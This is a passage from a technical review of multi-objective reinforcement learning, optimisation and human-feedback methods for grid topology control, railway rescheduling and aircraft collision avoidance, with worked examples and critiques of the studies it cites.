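| B | 2 | 99 | 109 | 115 | 121 |
| C | 4 | 80 | 100 | 112 | 124 |

None of the plans dominates another, so all three are on the front. An operator who wants to remove the overload with as few switchings as possible would choose B, but no weighted sum selects it, because B beats A only if the penalty per switching is below 6.5 and beats C only if the penalty is above 9.5. On a graph of the two objectives, B lies on the worse side of the straight line from A to C, in a non-convex part of the front. *Strategic Planning in Air Traffic Control as a Multi-objective Stochastic Optimization Problem* (2013) states that weighted sums in general reach only the convex parts of a front.

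Mixing policies at random removes such dents (see the section on constraints). Choosing between A and C by coin toss each day gives an average of 2 switchings and a load of 96%, which looks better than B. But the grid would fail the N-1 test on half the days, so the mixture is no substitute for B.

The program does find B if it caps one objective, for example by searching for the lowest load with at most 2 switchings. Repeating the search for every possible cap gives the whole front. This works well for objectives that take a few whole-number values, such as the number of switchings.

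### Measuring a set of plans

Researchers often compare sets of solutions by their hypervolume, the size of the region that a set dominates, measured from a fixed reference point that is worse than all of them. With two objectives, this is an area. Take 5 switchings and a load of 120% as the reference point. The area for the three plans is

$$(5-0)(120-112) + (5-2)(112-99) + (5-4)(99-80) = 40 + 39 + 19 = 98$$

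Without B, the last two terms become (5 − 4)(112 − 80) = 32, and the area falls to 72. A method that relies on weighted sums would therefore miss about a quarter of the hypervolume here.

A hypervolume means little by itself because its value depends on the reference point and on the units of each objective. It also ignores safety limits. For a given number of switchings, lowering the load from 105% to 95% adds as much area as lowering it from 95% to 85%, although only the first change removes an overload.

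### Several policies for a five-bus grid

Lautenbacher, Rajaei and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control*, trained sets of policies on a five-bus test grid in Grid2Op. They used three rewards:

- **Line loading** adds up the squares of the spare capacity on each line. An overloaded line counts as zero, however large the overload.
- **Topological deviation** gives a bonus if every substation has its normal connections, a small penalty if a few differ, and a larger one beyond a threshold.
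- **Switching frequency** works the same way, with the number of switching actions so far in an interval such as an hour or a day.

The agent learns with a version of PPO that predicts the return on each objective separately and then combines the results with a set of weights. Each training run therefore produces one policy for one set of weights. To choose the weights, the team used an algorithm called deep optimistic linear support:

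1. Train one policy for each objective, with all the weight on that objective.
2. Find the weights at which the best policy in the set changes from one to another.
3. Estimate how much a new policy could improve the result at each of these points, and train at the most promising one.
4. Add the new policy if it is the best for some weights, and repeat until a fixed number of training runs is complete.

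In the example with three plans, step 1 finds C and A. They tie when the penalty per switching action is 8, so the algorithm tries that weight next. B scores 115, which is worse than the 112 for A and C, so the algorithm never adds it. The method looks for the convex coverage set, which contains a best policy for each possible set of weights, so it leaves out any policy that lies in a dent in the trade-off curve.

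The team compared the algorithm with choosing weights at random, while still including the extreme weights from step 1. Average hypervolume was 44.6 for the algorithm and 37.4 for random weights, but the standard deviations were 27 and 32, so this difference is weak evidence that the algorithm is better. Its advantage was clearer on two other measures. Its policies were spaced about twice as densely along the front, and their average distance from the best known front was 0.84, compared with 2.22 for random weights. The true front is unknown, so the researchers built the best known front from the results of both methods.

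They also tested whether training on several objectives helps an agent keep the grid running. From each set, they took the policy that survived longest of those trained on more than one objective, and compared it with a policy trained only on line loading. The table gives the average share of a week that each survived.

| Test | Best policy from the set | Line loading only |
|---|---|---|
| Full training | 94.8% | 82.7% |
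| 75% of the training steps | 90.4% | 85.0% |
| 50% of the training steps | 95.3% | 73.4% |
| Full training, up to two line outages a day | 97.7% | 58.6% |
| Full training, up to four line outages a day | 90.3% | 66.5% |

The gain is 22 percentage points with half the training steps. Lautenbacher and colleagues suggest that agents learn useful habits earlier if they also receive rewards for switching less and staying near the normal topology. This is plausible because rules that keep an agent idle or restore the topology also lengthened survival in RL2Grid.

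However, the comparison favors the set, because the researchers picked its best policy by the same measure they then reported. If each policy had an even chance of surviving the week, the best of five would survive it 97% of the time. A fairer test would compare it with the best of an equal number of policies trained on line loading alone. The reduction in training steps is also per policy, and a set requires several policies. Surprisingly, the selected policies survived longer with half the training than with all of it, and the single-objective policies survived longer with four outages a day than with two. With only two test scenarios, differences of several points may be chance.

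### Day-ahead plans on TenneT's data

El Manyari, Fuxjäger and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Efficient Multi-Objective Optimisation for Real-World Power Grid Topology Control* that existing multi-objective methods can't handle a real grid because they have to explore many trade-offs during training. Their method trains an agent for one trade-off and produces the others afterwards. They tested it on historical data from TenneT, with 1,338 power lines and about 100,000 permitted topologies, each changing at most three substations. The two objectives are those in the example above, the highest N-1 load during the day and the number of switchings.

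Training still uses weights that the researchers set by hand. One agent handles each hour separately. Its reward gives a weight of 0.15 to a low N-1 load in that hour, 0.7 to the number of following hours in which the topology stays within limits, and 0.15 to a low load during those hours. A second agent, based on the game-playing program AlphaZero, plans the whole day. Its reward gives a weight of 0.95 to load and 0.05 to leaving the topology unchanged.

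After training, the agent proposes a topology for each hour of the new day. For each number of switchings, a planning program then tries every combination of switching times and keeps the plan with the lowest load. This is the search with caps described earlier, so it can find plans that lie in a dent in the trade-off curve. Finally, the program removes dominated plans. The whole process takes 4 to 7 minutes.

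The operator can choose only among plans made of topologies that the first agent proposed under its fixed weights. That agent's reward strongly favors topologies that last, so it may never propose one that relieves the grid very well but only for two hours.

El Manyari and colleagues count a day as solved if at least one plan keeps the N-1 load below 100% throughout. They compare their agents with the normal topology and three fixed expert strategies, such as switching off one particular line all day. The "expert set" takes the best of these four for each day.

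| Days | Hour-by-hour agent | AlphaZero agent | Expert set | Best fixed strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 training days | 49 | 49 | 38 | 36 |
| 31 other days from the same period | 31 | 31 | 24 | 23 |
| 181 later days | 137 | 136 | 126 | 123 |

The agents solved every new day from the training period, and the expert set solved 77% of them. On later days, when conditions had changed, the agents solved 76% and the expert set 70%, so most of the agents' advantage disappeared. A company that switched off one line every day would have solved only 14 fewer days than the better agent. The agents' lowest-load plans were at least practical, since El Manyari and colleagues report that they averaged fewer than two switchings.

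All these figures rest on a simplified model called DC power flow, which treats voltages as constant and ignores losses. The model is fast enough to test very many topologies, but it can't detect voltage problems. In *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites*, Westerbeck, Hilfrich and Witthaut (2026) searched for topologies with a DC model and checked the candidates with a full AC calculation. On one European grid, only 16.9% passed. About a quarter failed because the AC calculation showed no reduction in overloads, or more overloaded lines, although the DC model had predicted an improvement. Many others failed because the AC calculation found no solution, which they think often indicates voltage collapse. The pass rate could be quite different on TenneT's grid, but some of the 137 solved days would probably fail a full AC check.

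### Finding the front without learning

Day-ahead planning may not require an agent. In *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning*, Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues (2026) calculated the exact Pareto front for one heavily loaded day on part of the Dutch grid. The four objectives were N-1 load, the number of switchings, the hours spent outside the normal topology, and topological depth, which is the number of busbar couplers open at once. A coupler joins two busbars in a substation, and opening it splits the substation electrically.

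A good plan keeps each topology for several hours, so the method searches over blocks of consecutive hours, of which a day contains only 300. For each block, the program finds the lowest load that a single topology can achieve, and it then combines blocks into complete days. This took less than three minutes, not counting the power-flow calculations for 252,094 topologies that it needs beforehand.

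The front had 83 trade-offs. Some plans removed every N-1 overload, one of them with a single switching action, but only by keeping the grid out of its normal topology all day. An evolutionary algorithm, which improves a population of plans by random changes and recombination, found 9 of the 83 trade-offs in its best configuration, but none of its plans removed the overloads. An operator who saw only those plans would have concluded that the day required redispatch.

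Groeneveld and colleagues didn't test a learning agent, so nobody knows how close El Manyari and colleagues' plans come to the exact front. Their own study covers one day with perfect forecasts and the DC model. Their method also can't handle the number of individual switch operations between one topology and the next, an objective that TenneT considers important, because that number depends on pairs of topologies. Learning may still be useful for such objectives, or closer to real time, when hundreds of thousands of power flows would take too long to calculate.

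Planners at two European grid companies are testing a tool by Westerbeck and colleagues that also works without learning. It sorts topologies into 552 groups by how far they depart from the normal grid, and uses an evolutionary search to look for the best one in each group. On one grid, the best topology cut the total overload from 2,637 to 905 megawatts by disconnecting two lines or transformers and splitting two substations. Another reached 918 megawatts without splitting any substations. The 13-megawatt difference barely exceeds normal forecast errors, and Westerbeck and colleagues expect operators to prefer the simpler option. A weighted sum with a small weight on switching would have returned only the 905-megawatt topology. The remaining overload is acceptable at this stage because the companies plan redispatch afterwards.

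### GridOptions in TenneT's control room

TenneT already gives its operators a choice of plans through a tool called GridOptions. It uses optimisation and no reinforcement learning. Viebahn, Kop and colleagues (2024), in *GridOptions Tool*, describe the first version, which covers nine substations in a part of the Dutch 110-kilovolt grid where many solar parks want connections. It has five objectives:

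- a low load on the intact grid;
- a low N-1 load;
- few times of day at which the topology changes;
- few open busbar couplers;
- few switch operations from one topology to the next.

The tool first calculates DC power flows for all permitted topologies and keeps those that stay within limits for many hours. It then draws many sets of weights at random. For each set, it treats the day as a network of the possible topologies at each hour and finds the paths with the lowest weighted total. Because it keeps several of the best paths for each set of weights, it can also find plans that lie in a dent. In the example above, B is the third-best plan at a weight of 8. The tool adds plans that keep one topology all day, groups the results by the substations they affect, and selects 20 to 30. A full AC calculation checks these before operators see them.

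Operators compare the plans in a table that shows, for each hour, the highest loads, the number of substations to change and the number of open couplers. Yellow and red mark loads above warning thresholds. Operators prefer to leave all couplers closed if that is safe. Otherwise they look for a plan that removes the red hours, open its detailed N-1 results, and check a drawing of the substation to see which switches to operate. The operator makes the decision and carries it out. According to Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, simple plans often reduce the load on congested lines by 10–20%.

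The first deployment offered less choice than this design allows. Calculating new plans every day took too long, and operators would have had to study unfamiliar plans each evening before they could trust them. So TenneT gave them a fixed shortlist of plans. It checks the shortlist against each day's forecast and updates it about once a month in consultation with the operators.

Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, argue that showing operators evidence for and against several options makes better use of their expertise than giving them one recommendation to accept or reject. They expect this to reduce both blind trust and needless distrust. Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, tested GridOptions with all eight of its users, who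 are senior operators. Each worked through 11 small tasks. Nobody failed a task, and four needed no help. Three also carried out larger tasks and filled in standard questionnaires.

| Measure | Score out of 100 | Operators |
|---|---|---|
| Success in the tasks | 90 | 8 |
| Trust in AI support | 69 | 8 |
| Usability | 92 | 3 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 0 | 3 |

These are good results for the interface. The usability and workload scores are less reliable, because the researchers chose two of the three operators for their excellent results in the first round. The study also didn't measure whether operators chose better plans with the tool than without it. As the researchers point out, the study included no stressful situations and no cases in which the tool's suggestions were poor. So it can't show whether a list of options keeps operators from relying too much on a bad one.

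### Trains and airspace

Comparable work on railways is scarce. *Railway Operation Rescheduling System via Dynamic Simulation and Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a system that reschedules a whole line in less than three minutes after part of it becomes impassable, but the system optimises a single objective function that the designer specifies. A developer could build a multi-objective version in the existing Flatland simulator. Its 2026 reward already has separate terms for late arrival, skipped stops and cancelled trains, which the developer could keep apart instead of adding up.

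*Learning to recover* (2026) presents another approach, for rescheduling log trucks, that might suit trains. After a disruption, the planner has to balance the cost of a new schedule against how far it departs from the old one. An optimisation program finds the cheapest schedule for a given amount of change. Each run is slow and most amounts yield no new trade-off, so a reinforcement-learning agent decides which amount to try next and when to stop. Train dispatchers face a similar choice, since a schedule with less delay may require many more changes to routes and platforms.

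In 2013, *Strategic Planning in Air Traffic Control as a Multi-objective Stochastic Optimization Problem* proposed evolutionary search for air traffic planning. AI4REALNET now uses an interactive form of this search to divide airspace into sectors, according to CORDIS. Offering a set of options suits sector planning because supervisors make some of these decisions an hour or two ahead. A controller with two aircraft on converging paths has much less time to compare alternatives.

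### Who chooses the trade-off, and when

With a set of plans, the operator weighs the objectives instead of the designer, but people still have to choose those objectives. Any objective left off the list has no influence on which plans the operator sees. Groeneveld and colleagues' 83 trade-offs correspond to almost 164 million plans, an average of about 2 million each. Plans with identical scores can still differ in which substations they use and when, and one may require a switch that nobody can operate remotely. GridOptions partly addresses this by choosing plans that use different substations.

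Designers still make smaller choices that affect the result. Lautenbacher and colleagues had to set the thresholds and penalties within each reward. Westerbeck and colleagues' search ranks the candidates in each group of topologies by megawatts of overload, plus 50 for each line that an outage would overload and 200 for each line already overloaded. Operators comparing the finished plans don't see these numbers.

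Time pressure further limits the operator's role in choosing a trade-off. Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026), in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, asked TenneT operators to think aloud as they worked. When planning for the coming day, operators can weigh cost against risk and prepare several plans. In real time, they need one plan that quickly makes the grid safe. Reviewing 25 plans at 15 seconds each takes over six minutes, so an operator with five minutes to decide can't finish the list. The operator will then probably take one of the first plans, which means that whoever decided how to sort the list has in effect chosen the trade-off.

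A company can make that choice openly by agreeing on a rule in advance, for example to remove all overloads first and then minimise switching. Under this rule, it would choose plan B from the three at the start of this section. The rule needs no weights, but it allows a load of 99%, which leaves almost no room for forecast errors. Someone therefore has to decide how large a margin to require and how many extra switchings that margin is worth.

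## Using human judgement while the agent is trained

An operator may know which of two plans to run without being able to say how many extra switching actions a safety margin is worth. Human-in-the-loop training builds such judgements into the agent's reward or policy. People can contribute in four ways.

| What people supply | Example | How training uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings of single actions | A grid operator gives a topology change 4 out of 5 | The rating becomes part of the reward for that action |
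| Comparisons of two outcomes | A dispatcher prefers one rescheduling plan to another | A program looks for a reward that ranks outcomes the same way |
| Corrections during a run | A controller replaces the agent's turn with a climb | The agent learns to favour the replacement in that situation |
| Revisions of the reward | Engineers see too many instructions in a simulation and raise the penalty for them | The agent trains again with the new reward |

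Ratings give the agent immediate feedback, but they take up a lot of the operator's time. A simulated month in Grid2Op has about 8,000 steps, and at 10 seconds each an operator would need about 22 hours to rate them all. The operator would also have to foresee each action's effects hours later. Ratings can also reward the wrong behaviour, because the agent maximises their sum. If every good remedy for an overload earns 1 point, an agent that lets overloads arise and then relieves them earns more than one that prevents them.

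Corrections take less time, because the operator steps in only when something looks wrong. A correction shows that the operator preferred another action at that moment, but not by how much. If the operator doesn't correct an action, it may have been good, or the operator may have missed it. A long record of corrections is close to a set of demonstrations, and similar methods can learn from both.

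### Turning comparisons into a reward

The usual model of comparisons is the Bradley-Terry formula, named after two statisticians. It gives each outcome a utility *u*, a number for how good the outcome is, and assumes that people choose the better outcome more reliably when the difference is large. The probability that a person prefers *x* to *y* is

$$P(x \succ y) = \frac{e^{\,u(x)-u(y)}}{1+e^{\,u(x)-u(y)}}$$

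If two outcomes have equal utility, the probability that a person chooses either one is 50%. A difference of 1 raises the probability of choosing the outcome with higher utility to 73%, and a difference of 3 raises it to 95%. In reinforcement learning, the utility of an outcome is usually the sum of the rewards along the way, so a program that fits utilities to people's choices also produces a reward function.

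Suppose a train has broken down and a dispatcher compares two plans. Plan A holds other trains so that passengers can make two connections, which adds to the total delay. Plan B lets those trains leave, and passengers miss both connections. The designer assumes that each minute of delay lowers a plan's utility by *a* and each missed connection by *b*. The dispatcher chooses plan A in 8 of 10 comparisons when it adds 10 minutes of delay, and in 2 of 10 when it adds 30 minutes.

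Solving the formula for the difference in utility gives ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)), so the two results become

$$2b - 10a = \ln\frac{0.8}{0.2} \approx 1.39, \qquad 2b - 30a = \ln\frac{0.2}{0.8} \approx -1.39$$

Subtracting one equation from the other gives 20*a* = 2.77, so *a* is about 0.139 and *b* about 1.39. This dispatcher treats a missed connection as equal to 10 minutes of delay. If plan A added 15 minutes, the fitted formula predicts that the dispatcher would choose it 67% of the time. When there are more kinds of comparison than weights, usually no solution matches every result exactly, so the program picks the weights that make the recorded choices most probable.

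The weights are larger when the dispatcher chooses more consistently. If the results had been 6 of 10 and 4 of 10, a missed connection would still be worth 10 minutes, but both weights would be less than a third as large. A single comparison can't determine the weights. If the dispatcher chooses plan A once, a larger *b* always makes that choice more probable, so the best-fitting value of *b* is infinite. Designers therefore often start from a rough estimate and adjust it using the dispatcher's choices.

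*Learning an Urban Air Mobility Encounter Model from Expert Preferences* (2019) notes that learning from preferences, unlike inverse reinforcement learning, doesn't require the expert to demonstrate the best behaviour. This helps in complicated tasks, where recognising a good result is often easier than producing one.

### How engineers set the costs of ACAS X

TCAS, the collision-avoidance system that airliners carry, follows hand-written rules that are hard to change. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) reports that one revision with only a few changes took nearly six years to develop and validate. For its intended successor, ACAS X, engineers instead wrote a cost function and had a computer work out the advice from it.

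Aircraft collision avoidance can be modelled as a Markov decision process. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) explains that the state for vertical advice has five parts: the difference in altitude, the vertical speed of each of the two aircraft, the previous advice, and the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation. A collision incurs a large penalty. Issuing, strengthening or reversing advice incurs smaller penalties, to discourage unnecessary alerts. *Collision Avoidance System Optimization for Closely Spaced Parallel Operations through Surrogate Modeling* (Smith, 2013) reports that the collision avoidance system TCAS alerts so often on approaches to some parallel runways that pilots often suppress its advice.

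The computer solves the problem by dynamic programming. It starts at the moment when the aircraft would meet and works backwards, calculating the expected cost of every piece of advice in every state. The aircraft looks up the results in a table during flight. This is not reinforcement learning, because the computer doesn't learn by trial and error. Engineers give it the transition probabilities, including how pilots and other aircraft are likely to behave.

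Human judgement shaped the costs. Holland and colleagues describe nine versions of the system, produced over fifteen months by repeating the same cycle:

1. Compute a table from the current costs.
2. Simulate it in millions of encounters generated from radar data, and in more than 100,000 real encounters recorded near busy airports.
3. Compare the results with those of TCAS, inspect individual encounters, and rank the problems.
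4. Change the costs that relate to these problems, or add new ones.

The first version reversed its advice, for example from "climb" to "descend", nearly five times as often as TCAS. In one encounter it did so ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to resolve the conflict. The team raised the penalty for a reversal and made the penalty for any further reversal infinite. The first three versions also issued more orders to climb or descend than TCAS, though fewer alerts overall. The team therefore raised the general penalty for an alert and added a penalty that depends on how much the advice differs from the aircraft's current vertical speed.

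In simulation, the ninth version had 59% less collision risk than TCAS, about two-thirds fewer reversals, and 28% fewer disruptive alerts. It did slightly worse on one measure, strengthening its advice during an encounter 6% more often. The team had required ACAS X to match TCAS on every measure, but Holland and colleagues attribute this increase to starting with the mildest safe advice.

*Multi-Objective Optimization of Next-Generation Aircraft Collision Avoidance Software* (Lepird, 2015) later also used comparisons, to set the weight of each performance measure in a program that tunes the costs automatically. In a small test, the initial guess was 0.99 for near-collisions and 0.01 for alerts, which made the program neglect alerts. An expert then compared some of the resulting designs, and this corrected the weights to 0.51 and 0.49. The program scales each measure by its target rate before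 weighting it, so the near-equal weights don't mean that an alert is as bad as a near-collision.

For the full system, Lepird's team asked the US aviation regulator, the European research programme SESAR, potential vendors and pilots' associations which of five leading designs they preferred. The program then revised the weights of twelve measures. The new weights agreed with the experts' separate comments, and the sponsors liked the designs that followed.

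Lepird cautions that the results would probably have improved anyway, because the second round of tuning started where the first had ended, and that no control run used the old weights. The figures justify this caution, since one measure didn't improve although its weight rose almost sevenfold, while another improved by 90% with half its former weight. Lepird also withheld the names of the twelve measures to avoid exposing the sponsor's priorities to public criticism, so outsiders can't judge the trade-off the experts chose.

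Katz and colleagues describe tests outside the simulator that showed further changes were needed. The tests included 279 scripted encounters in the air and a nine-month evaluation in normal operations. The standards body RTCA accepted ACAS X as the successor to TCAS in September 2018, according to *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018).

ACAS X is good evidence that experts can turn even a poor first cost function into a workable one by revising it after seeing results. It is weaker evidence that this would work for a reinforcement-learning agent. When ACAS X gave bad advice, the engineers could look for the cause in the costs or the model, because the program had calculated a policy that was nearly optimal given those costs and that model. A learning agent can behave badly even when the reward is sound, as Flatland's deadlocked trains did, and changing the reward may then make matters worse.

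The method also works only when the possible states fit in a table. Five variables are enough to describe two aircraft, but a large power grid has far too many states. Deep reinforcement learning doesn't need a table, and *Reward Function Optimization of a Deep Reinforcement Learning Collision Avoidance System* (2022) tunes the reward for such an agent. Katz and colleagues warn that these techniques are often brittle and need careful tuning to be safe.

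Even ACAS X adds to its original costs during flight, according to Katz and colleagues. The added costs cover requirements that are hard to include in the decision process, such as not advising aircraft to descend when they are near the ground.

### Warning operators with a limited attention budget

Human judgement can also determine when an agent should ask for help. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes a competition in which agents ran part of a 118-substation test grid through 24 simulated weeks. An opponent disconnected a line about once a day. An agent with little confidence in its own actions could warn the operator and identify which of three regions it expected trouble in.

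Each warning used one unit of an "attention budget", which held at most three units and recovered at 1.5 units a day, or one unit every 16 hours. The warning score made up 30% of the total score, and the cost of operating the grid made up the rest. An agent's warning score was 100 for any week without a blackout, and −200 if a blackout came without a valid warning.

A valid warning had to come between 10 and 60 minutes before the blackout. The organisers considered 35 minutes ideal, because the operator needs time to study the problem but a very early warning isn't specific enough. For a warning *m* minutes ahead, the published rule is

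$$S = 100\left(1 - \frac{|35-m|}{25}\right) \times F$$

where *F* is 1 for the right region and 0.67 for the wrong one. By this rule, a warning 45 minutes ahead earns 60 points, or 40 with the wrong region. The scores in the results don't fit the rule, but they do fit a version in which the fraction is squared. In that version, the same warning earns 84 or 56.

The two best agents each kept the grid running in 16 of the 24 weeks. The winner gave a valid warning before five of its eight blackouts, and the runner-up before four of eight. The winner used a neural network to predict how actions would affect line loads, searched for sequences of up to four actions, and simulated the best candidates. It sent a warning only if no sequence relieved the overload.

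The runner-up relied more on rules that reacted to any overload, and added a learned model of when a warning was appropriate. It had less than one unit of attention left 10% of the time, compared with 1.5% for the winner. In one scenario, it sent its last warning 75 minutes before the blackout, which was too early to count.

Neither agent was good at locating the problem. If the squared version of the rule is correct, only one of their nine valid warnings named the right region, whereas random guessing would get three right on average. Many blackouts without a valid warning came soon after the loss of a high-voltage line, which left little time for a warning.

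Marot and colleagues also found that failures are harder to predict when the agent is more capable. They tested a rule that sends a warning if one line is out of service and another is overloaded. It gave valid warnings in 14 of 24 scenarios when the agent did nothing, but in only 10 when an expert program controlled the grid. The program often solved the problem after a warning had already used some of the operator's attention. Simulating further outages raised the numbers of scenarios with valid warnings to 21 and 13.

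No real operators took part, so the competition can't show whether people would trust the warnings or make good use of the 35 minutes. The score also doesn't penalise false alarms directly, so an agent could send about 13 in a quiet week without losing a point. An operator would probably have stopped paying attention by then. To set a realistic budget, a grid company would have to measure how its own operators respond.

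### Interactive sector design and co-learning

AI4REALNET's interactive program for dividing airspace into sectors uses CMA-ES, an evolutionary method, according to CORDIS. *Improving through Interaction* (2026), which covers CMA-ES in general, explains that the method suits human feedback because people only have to rank the candidates, not score them.

In a simplified, invented example, the program has to place one sector boundary. It proposes lines 10, 20, 30 and 40 miles east of an airport, centred on 25. The supervisor ranks the lines at 30 and 40 miles highest because they leave the busiest crossing point inside one sector. The program then moves its centre to 35 and proposes new lines around it. With several boundaries, the program also learns which changes work well together and adjusts the spread of its proposals accordingly. The result is a sector plan rather than a policy, so when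 traffic changes, the supervisor has to either repeat the process or reuse the plan.

CMA-ES tends to propose candidates close to its current centre. These can look so similar that people rank them inconsistently, which makes the method less effective, according to *Improving through Interaction*. For example, two sector boundaries a mile apart may look the same to a supervisor even if one cuts through a busy route. According to CORDIS, AI4REALNET's version gives people transparency and control, but CORDIS reports no measurements of the sectors or of the supervisors' workload.

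The project also works on co-learning, which Mussi and colleagues define as people and AI continuously learning from each other to improve their joint performance. An operator might learn from the agent that a rarely used topology relieves a line, and the agent might learn which substations to leave alone when the operator refuses its suggestions. On a highly automated railway, supervisors could adjust the system's priorities and delay thresholds after reviewing its performance. Mussi and colleagues acknowledge that real-world examples of co-learning are still limited.

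According to Bessa's *AINETUS*, the project's software includes a co-learning agent for power grids and an interface that shows operators suggestions they can adopt. The partners planned to integrate the components on a machine at RTE in April 2026. CORDIS describes a test plan with 12 scenarios and 62 performance indicators, including measures of trust and workload. It gives no results for co-learning, so it is unclear whether operators and agents that learn together do better than operators with a fixed assistant.

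Experiments with real operators have mostly tested finished tools, as TenneT did with GridOptions. *Real-time validation of an AI-based solution for tactical air traffic complexity prediction* describes a similar test in aviation, in which traffic-flow managers, controllers and supervisors used a system called ASTRA in real-time simulations. ASTRA predicts complex traffic up to an hour ahead and suggests changes of level, speed or route. Such tests can show whether a tool is useful, but the agent learns from the operators' judgements only if developers feed them back into training.

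A language model could supply some of the judgements instead of the experts, as in the grid method by Tu and colleagues. This could save the experts time, but only if they don't have to check every answer. Any mistake they miss becomes part of the reward.

### Limited time, disagreement and rare emergencies

All these methods take time from people who are also responsible for running a network. The ACAS X team inspected only hundreds of the more than 100,000 recorded encounters by hand. When the engineers found an undesirable behaviour, they described it in general terms so that a program could search for it in all the other encounters. One expert judgement could therefore improve the evaluation of every later version.

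Choosing comparisons carefully also saves time. In Lepird's tests with simulated experts, a program that picked comparisons to reduce its uncertainty as much as possible learned the experts' preferences faster than one that picked them at random. This approach helps most when the reward has only a few weights to learn. A neural network that has to learn a whole reward from comparisons needs far more comparisons.

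Experts also contradict themselves and one another. The Bradley-Terry formula allows for occasional mistakes. Lepird's method, which makes this allowance, kept improving when simulated experts gave inconsistent answers, while an older method that doesn't make it stopped improving early. But experts can also disagree because they have different priorities. If half of a railway's dispatchers treat a missed connection as 5 minutes of delay and the other half as 15, a program that pools their choices may arrive at 10, which none of them believes. Fitting each group separately would reveal the difference, and the railway could then decide which value to use. In aviation, regulators, manufacturers, pilots and controllers settle such questions in standards committees, which are slow but make someone responsible for the answer.

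Few operators have experienced the emergencies that matter most, but an expert can judge a simulated emergency without having lived through one. Katz and colleagues describe adaptive stress testing, which uses reinforcement learning to find the most likely ways for a system to fail. Developers can show experts these failures in simulation instead of waiting for them to occur.

However, the experts' judgement is then only as reliable as the simulation. A reward fitted to ordinary cases may also fail in unusual ones. The dispatcher in the example compared delays of 10 and 30 minutes, and those choices are little guide to handling a train stuck in a tunnel with 400 passengers. For such cases, a constraint or a shield is safer than a weight learned from everyday choices.

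People may also judge a plan by how it looks. A dispatcher may prefer a timetable with few visible changes even if it leaves no time to absorb another delay. Developers can reduce this bias by simulating further disruptions for each plan and showing experts the results alongside it. They can also test the finished agent on measures the experts didn't see, to catch plans that only look good.

How advice appears to pilots can affect safety. Holland and colleagues note that pilots are reluctant to climb towards an aircraft above them, even when crossing its altitude is the safest option. The ACAS X team made advice to cross another aircraft's altitude rarer but kept it for encounters that require it. If the team had ignored the pilots' reluctance, simulations that assume pilots follow the advice might have overstated the system's safety. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany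 after the pilots of one followed a controller's instruction that contradicted the advice from TCAS.

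## Inferring a reward from what operators do

Operators also show what they want through their ordinary decisions, without rating or comparing anything. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) takes recordings of an expert's decisions, called demonstrations, and searches for a reward that would explain them, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and searches for the best policy. A designer can then train an agent on the inferred reward.

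Imitation learning uses the same recordings but trains a policy to copy the expert's choices without inferring a reward. Suppose a grid operator splits a certain substation around noon on sunny days. An imitating agent learns to do the same, while an agent trained with IRL might learn that the operator wants low line loads and few switchings. If the company later builds a line that makes the split unnecessary, the imitating agent will probably keep splitting the substation, but an agent with the right reward can work out that it should stop. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) lists this as an advantage of IRL, because a reward is a compact description of someone's preferences that developers can transfer to another agent.

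The advantage depends on inferring the right reward. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) distinguish two uses of IRL. Any reward that produces the expert's behaviour is enough for developers who only want to copy the expert. The reward has to match the expert's preferences if developers want to know what those preferences are, or if the agent has to cope with a changed network.

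### Maximum-entropy IRL step by step

Ziebart and colleagues introduced the best-known method for inferring a reward, which has four steps, in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008). They developed it to model drivers' routes, using data they describe as noisy and imperfect.

1. The designer chooses features, which are quantities that might matter to the expert, such as minutes of delay. For a trajectory τ (the sequence of states and actions in one episode), the program adds up each feature: $f(\tau) = \sum_t \phi(s_t,a_t)$. The method assumes that the reward for the trajectory is a weighted sum of these totals, $\theta \cdot f(\tau)$, with unknown weights θ.
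2. The method assumes that the expert usually chooses good trajectories and sometimes worse ones:

$$P(\tau \mid \theta) = \frac{e^{\,\theta\cdot f(\tau)}}{Z(\theta)}, \qquad Z(\theta) = \sum_{\tau'} e^{\,\theta\cdot f(\tau')}$$

3. The program compares the average features in the demonstrations, $\bar f$, with the averages that the current weights predict, and moves the weights to reduce the difference: $\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\big(\bar f - \mathbb{E}_\theta[f(\tau)]\big)$, where η is a step size.
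4. It repeats step 3 until the two averages match. These weights make the demonstrations as probable as possible.

With only two possible trajectories, the formula in step 2 is the Bradley-Terry formula for comparisons.

Suppose a dispatcher has faced the same kind of disruption 100 times and had three plans to choose from.

| Plan | Delay (minutes) | Route changes | Times chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
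| A | 10 | 3 | 45 |
| B | 20 | 1 | 45 |
| C | 40 | 0 | 10 |

The dispatcher's choices average 17.5 minutes of delay and 1.8 route changes. With both weights at 0, the model picks each plan a third of the time, which gives 23.3 minutes and 1.33 changes. That is too much delay, so the program lowers the weight on delay. After one update with a step size of 0.01, the averages are 16.2 minutes and 2.06 changes. The model now changes routes too often, so the program starts to penalise route changes as well. The averages match when the penalty is 0.1 per minute of delay and 0.5 per route change, so this dispatcher treats a route change as equal to five minutes of delay.

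Many distributions over trajectories have the same average features as the demonstrations. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning picks the most random of these, the one with the highest entropy, so it assumes nothing about the expert beyond those averages. If the expert's real reward is a weighted sum of the chosen features, an agent that matches the averages earns the same expected return as the expert, even if the inferred weights are wrong. This guarantee holds only on the network where the expert worked.

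The formula in step 2 is exact only when each action has only one possible outcome. When outcomes are partly random, it treats lucky ones as if the expert had chosen them. Maximum causal entropy IRL corrects this by modelling each action given what the expert knew at the time. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call it the most popular form of IRL.

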